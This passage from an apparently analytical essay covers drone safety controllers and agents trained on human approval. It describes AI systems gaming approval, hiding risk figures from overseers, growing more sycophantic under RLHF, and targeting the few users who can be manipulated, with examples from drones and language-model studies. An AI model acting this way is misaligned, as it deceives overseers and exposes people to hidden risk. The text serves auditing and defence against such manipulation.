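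| Assumes they ignore it, mission only | −878 | −711 |

Manipulation gives the best score if people do the opposite of advice they distrust, but the worst if they ignore it, which seems more plausible for someone deciding whether to wear protective gear. These results involved no human participants, but an experiment in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) supports the general point. Teams performed worse when the robot had the wrong model of its partner's attitude to risk, both in simulation and with real people.

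### Keeping a distance that people find safe

In *TRUST-UP*, Deng, Lyu and colleagues describe a controller for drones that pursue other drones. They point out that a drone can swerve at the last second and miss a pedestrian, but still look dangerously out of control. They therefore propose a "trust radius" around people, larger than the clearance needed around an object. The controller models human judgment as this single distance and doesn't estimate anyone's trust.

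A neural network, trained by trial and error, proposes commands for following the target. A safety filter then checks each command and, if necessary, replaces it with the closest one that meets three conditions. Two of them concern distance:

separation margin = (distance to an obstacle or another drone)² − *r*²

tracking margin = *R*² − (distance to the target)²

Both margins must stay at zero or above, so the drone stays at least *r* away from everything and within sensor range *R* of its target. The third condition limits how hard the drone can accelerate, and the limit loosens in emergencies. The mathematical guarantee assumes that at least one command always meets all three conditions. The ship-avoiding autopilot at Georgia Tech used a similar margin and sometimes found no safe command.

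Deng and colleagues tested the controller in simulations with two pursuers, two targets and two fixed obstacles, setting *r* to 0.5 and *R* to 1. When the neural network ran alone, a pursuer hit an obstacle and both pursuers lost their targets. Adding the filter kept the drones within both limits.

The paper has no evidence from human subjects. The researchers set the radii themselves and didn't ask anyone whether 0.5 felt safe. The simulation also used the same radius for drones and obstacles, so it left out the larger zone around people that the design is meant to protect. The results support the claim that the controller can keep a chosen distance, but the right distance is still unknown.

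A single radius may not suit everyone. In Wögerbauer and colleagues' experiment, preferred distances averaged 1.84 m with a standard deviation of about 0.8 m. If these distances were normally distributed, a radius of about 3.2 m would satisfy 95% of people. Deng and colleagues leave it to future work to adapt the radius to people's movements and bodily signals.

A drone that stays further from people is usually less likely to hit them, so in this case flying in a way that looks safer mostly makes it safer too.

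### Rewarding approval

The far drone route looks safer than the near one but loses more drones, about 96 per 1,000 flights compared with 80. If an overseer approves the far route 90% of the time and the near route 30% of the time, an agent that earns a point for each approval will propose the far route.

Even an agent that earns points only for completed flights will choose the far route. Multiplying the chance of approval by the chance of completing an approved flight gives 0.90 × 0.904 = 81% for the far route and 0.30 × 0.92 = 28% for the near route. This choice is defensible if nothing will change the overseer's mind, since a slightly riskier flight may be better than none. But the agent could also show the overseer the loss figures. It gains from doing so if the overseer would then approve the near route more than about 88% of the time, whereas an agent that earns points for approval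 alone can only lose points by revealing that the far route is riskier.

The problem gets worse when the agent can search for routes with low danger scores. In the invented formula for one operator's judgment, a closest distance of 4 km adds 1 point of danger and each exposed segment adds 0.1. The near route scores 4.1. A route that stays 4 km away but has 30 exposed segments scores 4.0. With a 1% chance of loss on each segment, that route would lose 26% of drones, more than three times as many as the near route. The formula came from routes with at most 12 segments, and a real operator might well notice 30. But an agent that searches thousands of routes for a low score will tend to find the ones whose danger the formula, or the operator, underestimates most.

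A developer could cause this by accident by training a planner on operators' ratings. A seller could do it on purpose by demonstrating only routes that stay far from threats or by leaving exposed segments off the display. A military could make a drone fly more smoothly to reassure commanders or the people living under its path, without making it less likely to crash.

The best evidence about training on approval comes from language models, which developers commonly train with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people sometimes prefer an answer because it looks right, this training can reward wrong answers that look right.

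Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how this increases agreement with users' false beliefs. In the simplest case, where all agreeing answers get one score and all correcting answers get another, their formula reduces to

new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(β × reward gap)

where the reward gap is how much higher agreeing answers score, and β is the strength of the training. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 40% of the time and the gap is 0.5. Agreement rises to 52% when β is 1 and to 75% when β is 3. Shapira and colleagues report that reward gaps were common in their experiments and changed the models' behaviour in every configuration they considered. They also derive a penalty for agreement that stops the training from increasing it.

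The problem can also affect answers that people are supposed to check. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that training on an imperfect reward led models to persuade human evaluators even when the answers were wrong. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. Similarly, a drone planner that switched from the far route to the near one would lose fewer drones but get fewer approvals.

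An agent that models individual people can also mislead only some of them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to target them and behaved appropriately with the rest. If an agent similarly misled 2% of drone overseers, an auditor who interviewed 50 at random would have a 36% chance of missing everyone who had been misled.

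### Informing or manipulating an overseer

Banning agents from adapting to people would be a mistake. Webb and Hunt suggest that robots use lights or sounds to show their state, and that teams agree in advance when a robot should signal uncertainty. Participants in their earlier experiment were especially frustrated when a robot stayed close by but stopped responding because communications had failed. A light showing that the link was down might have helped. In contested space, such a signal should go to the overseer's display, where an opponent can't see it.

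An agent can also avoid alarming people needlessly. In Wang and colleagues' flight tests, a small aeroplane's nose-down motion lowered the pilot's trust even though the motion was objectively safe. If the software flew more gently and avoided that motion, the pilot would judge the aeroplane's safety more accurately.

An auditor can first check whether a change moves judged risk towards actual risk to tell this kind of adaptation from manipulation. Suppose an overseer thinks the far route has a 5% chance of loss, when the true figure is 9.6%. A note that adds up the risk of the ten segments might raise the estimate to 9%, while a display that hides the segments might lower it to 3%. The display misleads the overseer, while the note informs them even though it makes approval less likely.

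The auditor has to check this route by route, because an average can hide a larger error on one route. For example, one route might have a 2% chance of loss and another 20%, while the overseer estimates 16% for both. If a reassuring voice lowers both estimates to 11%, the average estimate matches the average risk, but the error on the dangerous route grows from 4 percentage points to 9.

The check should also cover every belief that the change affects. The robot's deliberate failures in Chen and colleagues' work would lead people to judge its ability with the glass more accurately but its ability with bottles less accurately. Training a drone to fly smoothly everywhere might prevent some false alarms, but it would also remove a useful warning sign, because erratic flights were usually unsafe in Khatiri and colleagues' data.

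A second test is whether the overseer knows what the agent adapts and why, including whether it treats some overseers differently. The auditor can ask whether the adaptation would still work if the overseer knew about it. A deliberate failure wouldn't, because it works only if people take it for a real one, whereas a warning light works better when people know what it means. Disclosing the adaptation in a manual that nobody reads doesn't count for much, so the auditor should also ask overseers what they think the agent is doing.

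Disclosure isn't enough by itself, because an overseer may know that a drone flies smoothly to reassure people and still feel reassured. A lack of disclosure also doesn't prove bad intent, since a developer who trained a planner on ratings may not know what the planner has learned.

Both tests depend on a third, whether someone independent has measured the actual risk. If the developer's simulator puts the chance of loss on each far segment at 0.5% instead of 1%, the far route appears to have a 4.9% chance of loss. The overseer's estimate of 5% then looks almost exactly right, and the misleading plan passes the first test. Counting real losses would take thousands of flights on each route, so the independent party needs access to the simulator and its assumptions about the opponent.

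With that access, the auditor can run the planner on the same missions with and without the judgment model, and compare the approval rate and the actual risk. In the example above, adding the judgment model would raise approval from 30% to 90% and the chance of loss from 8% to 9.6%.
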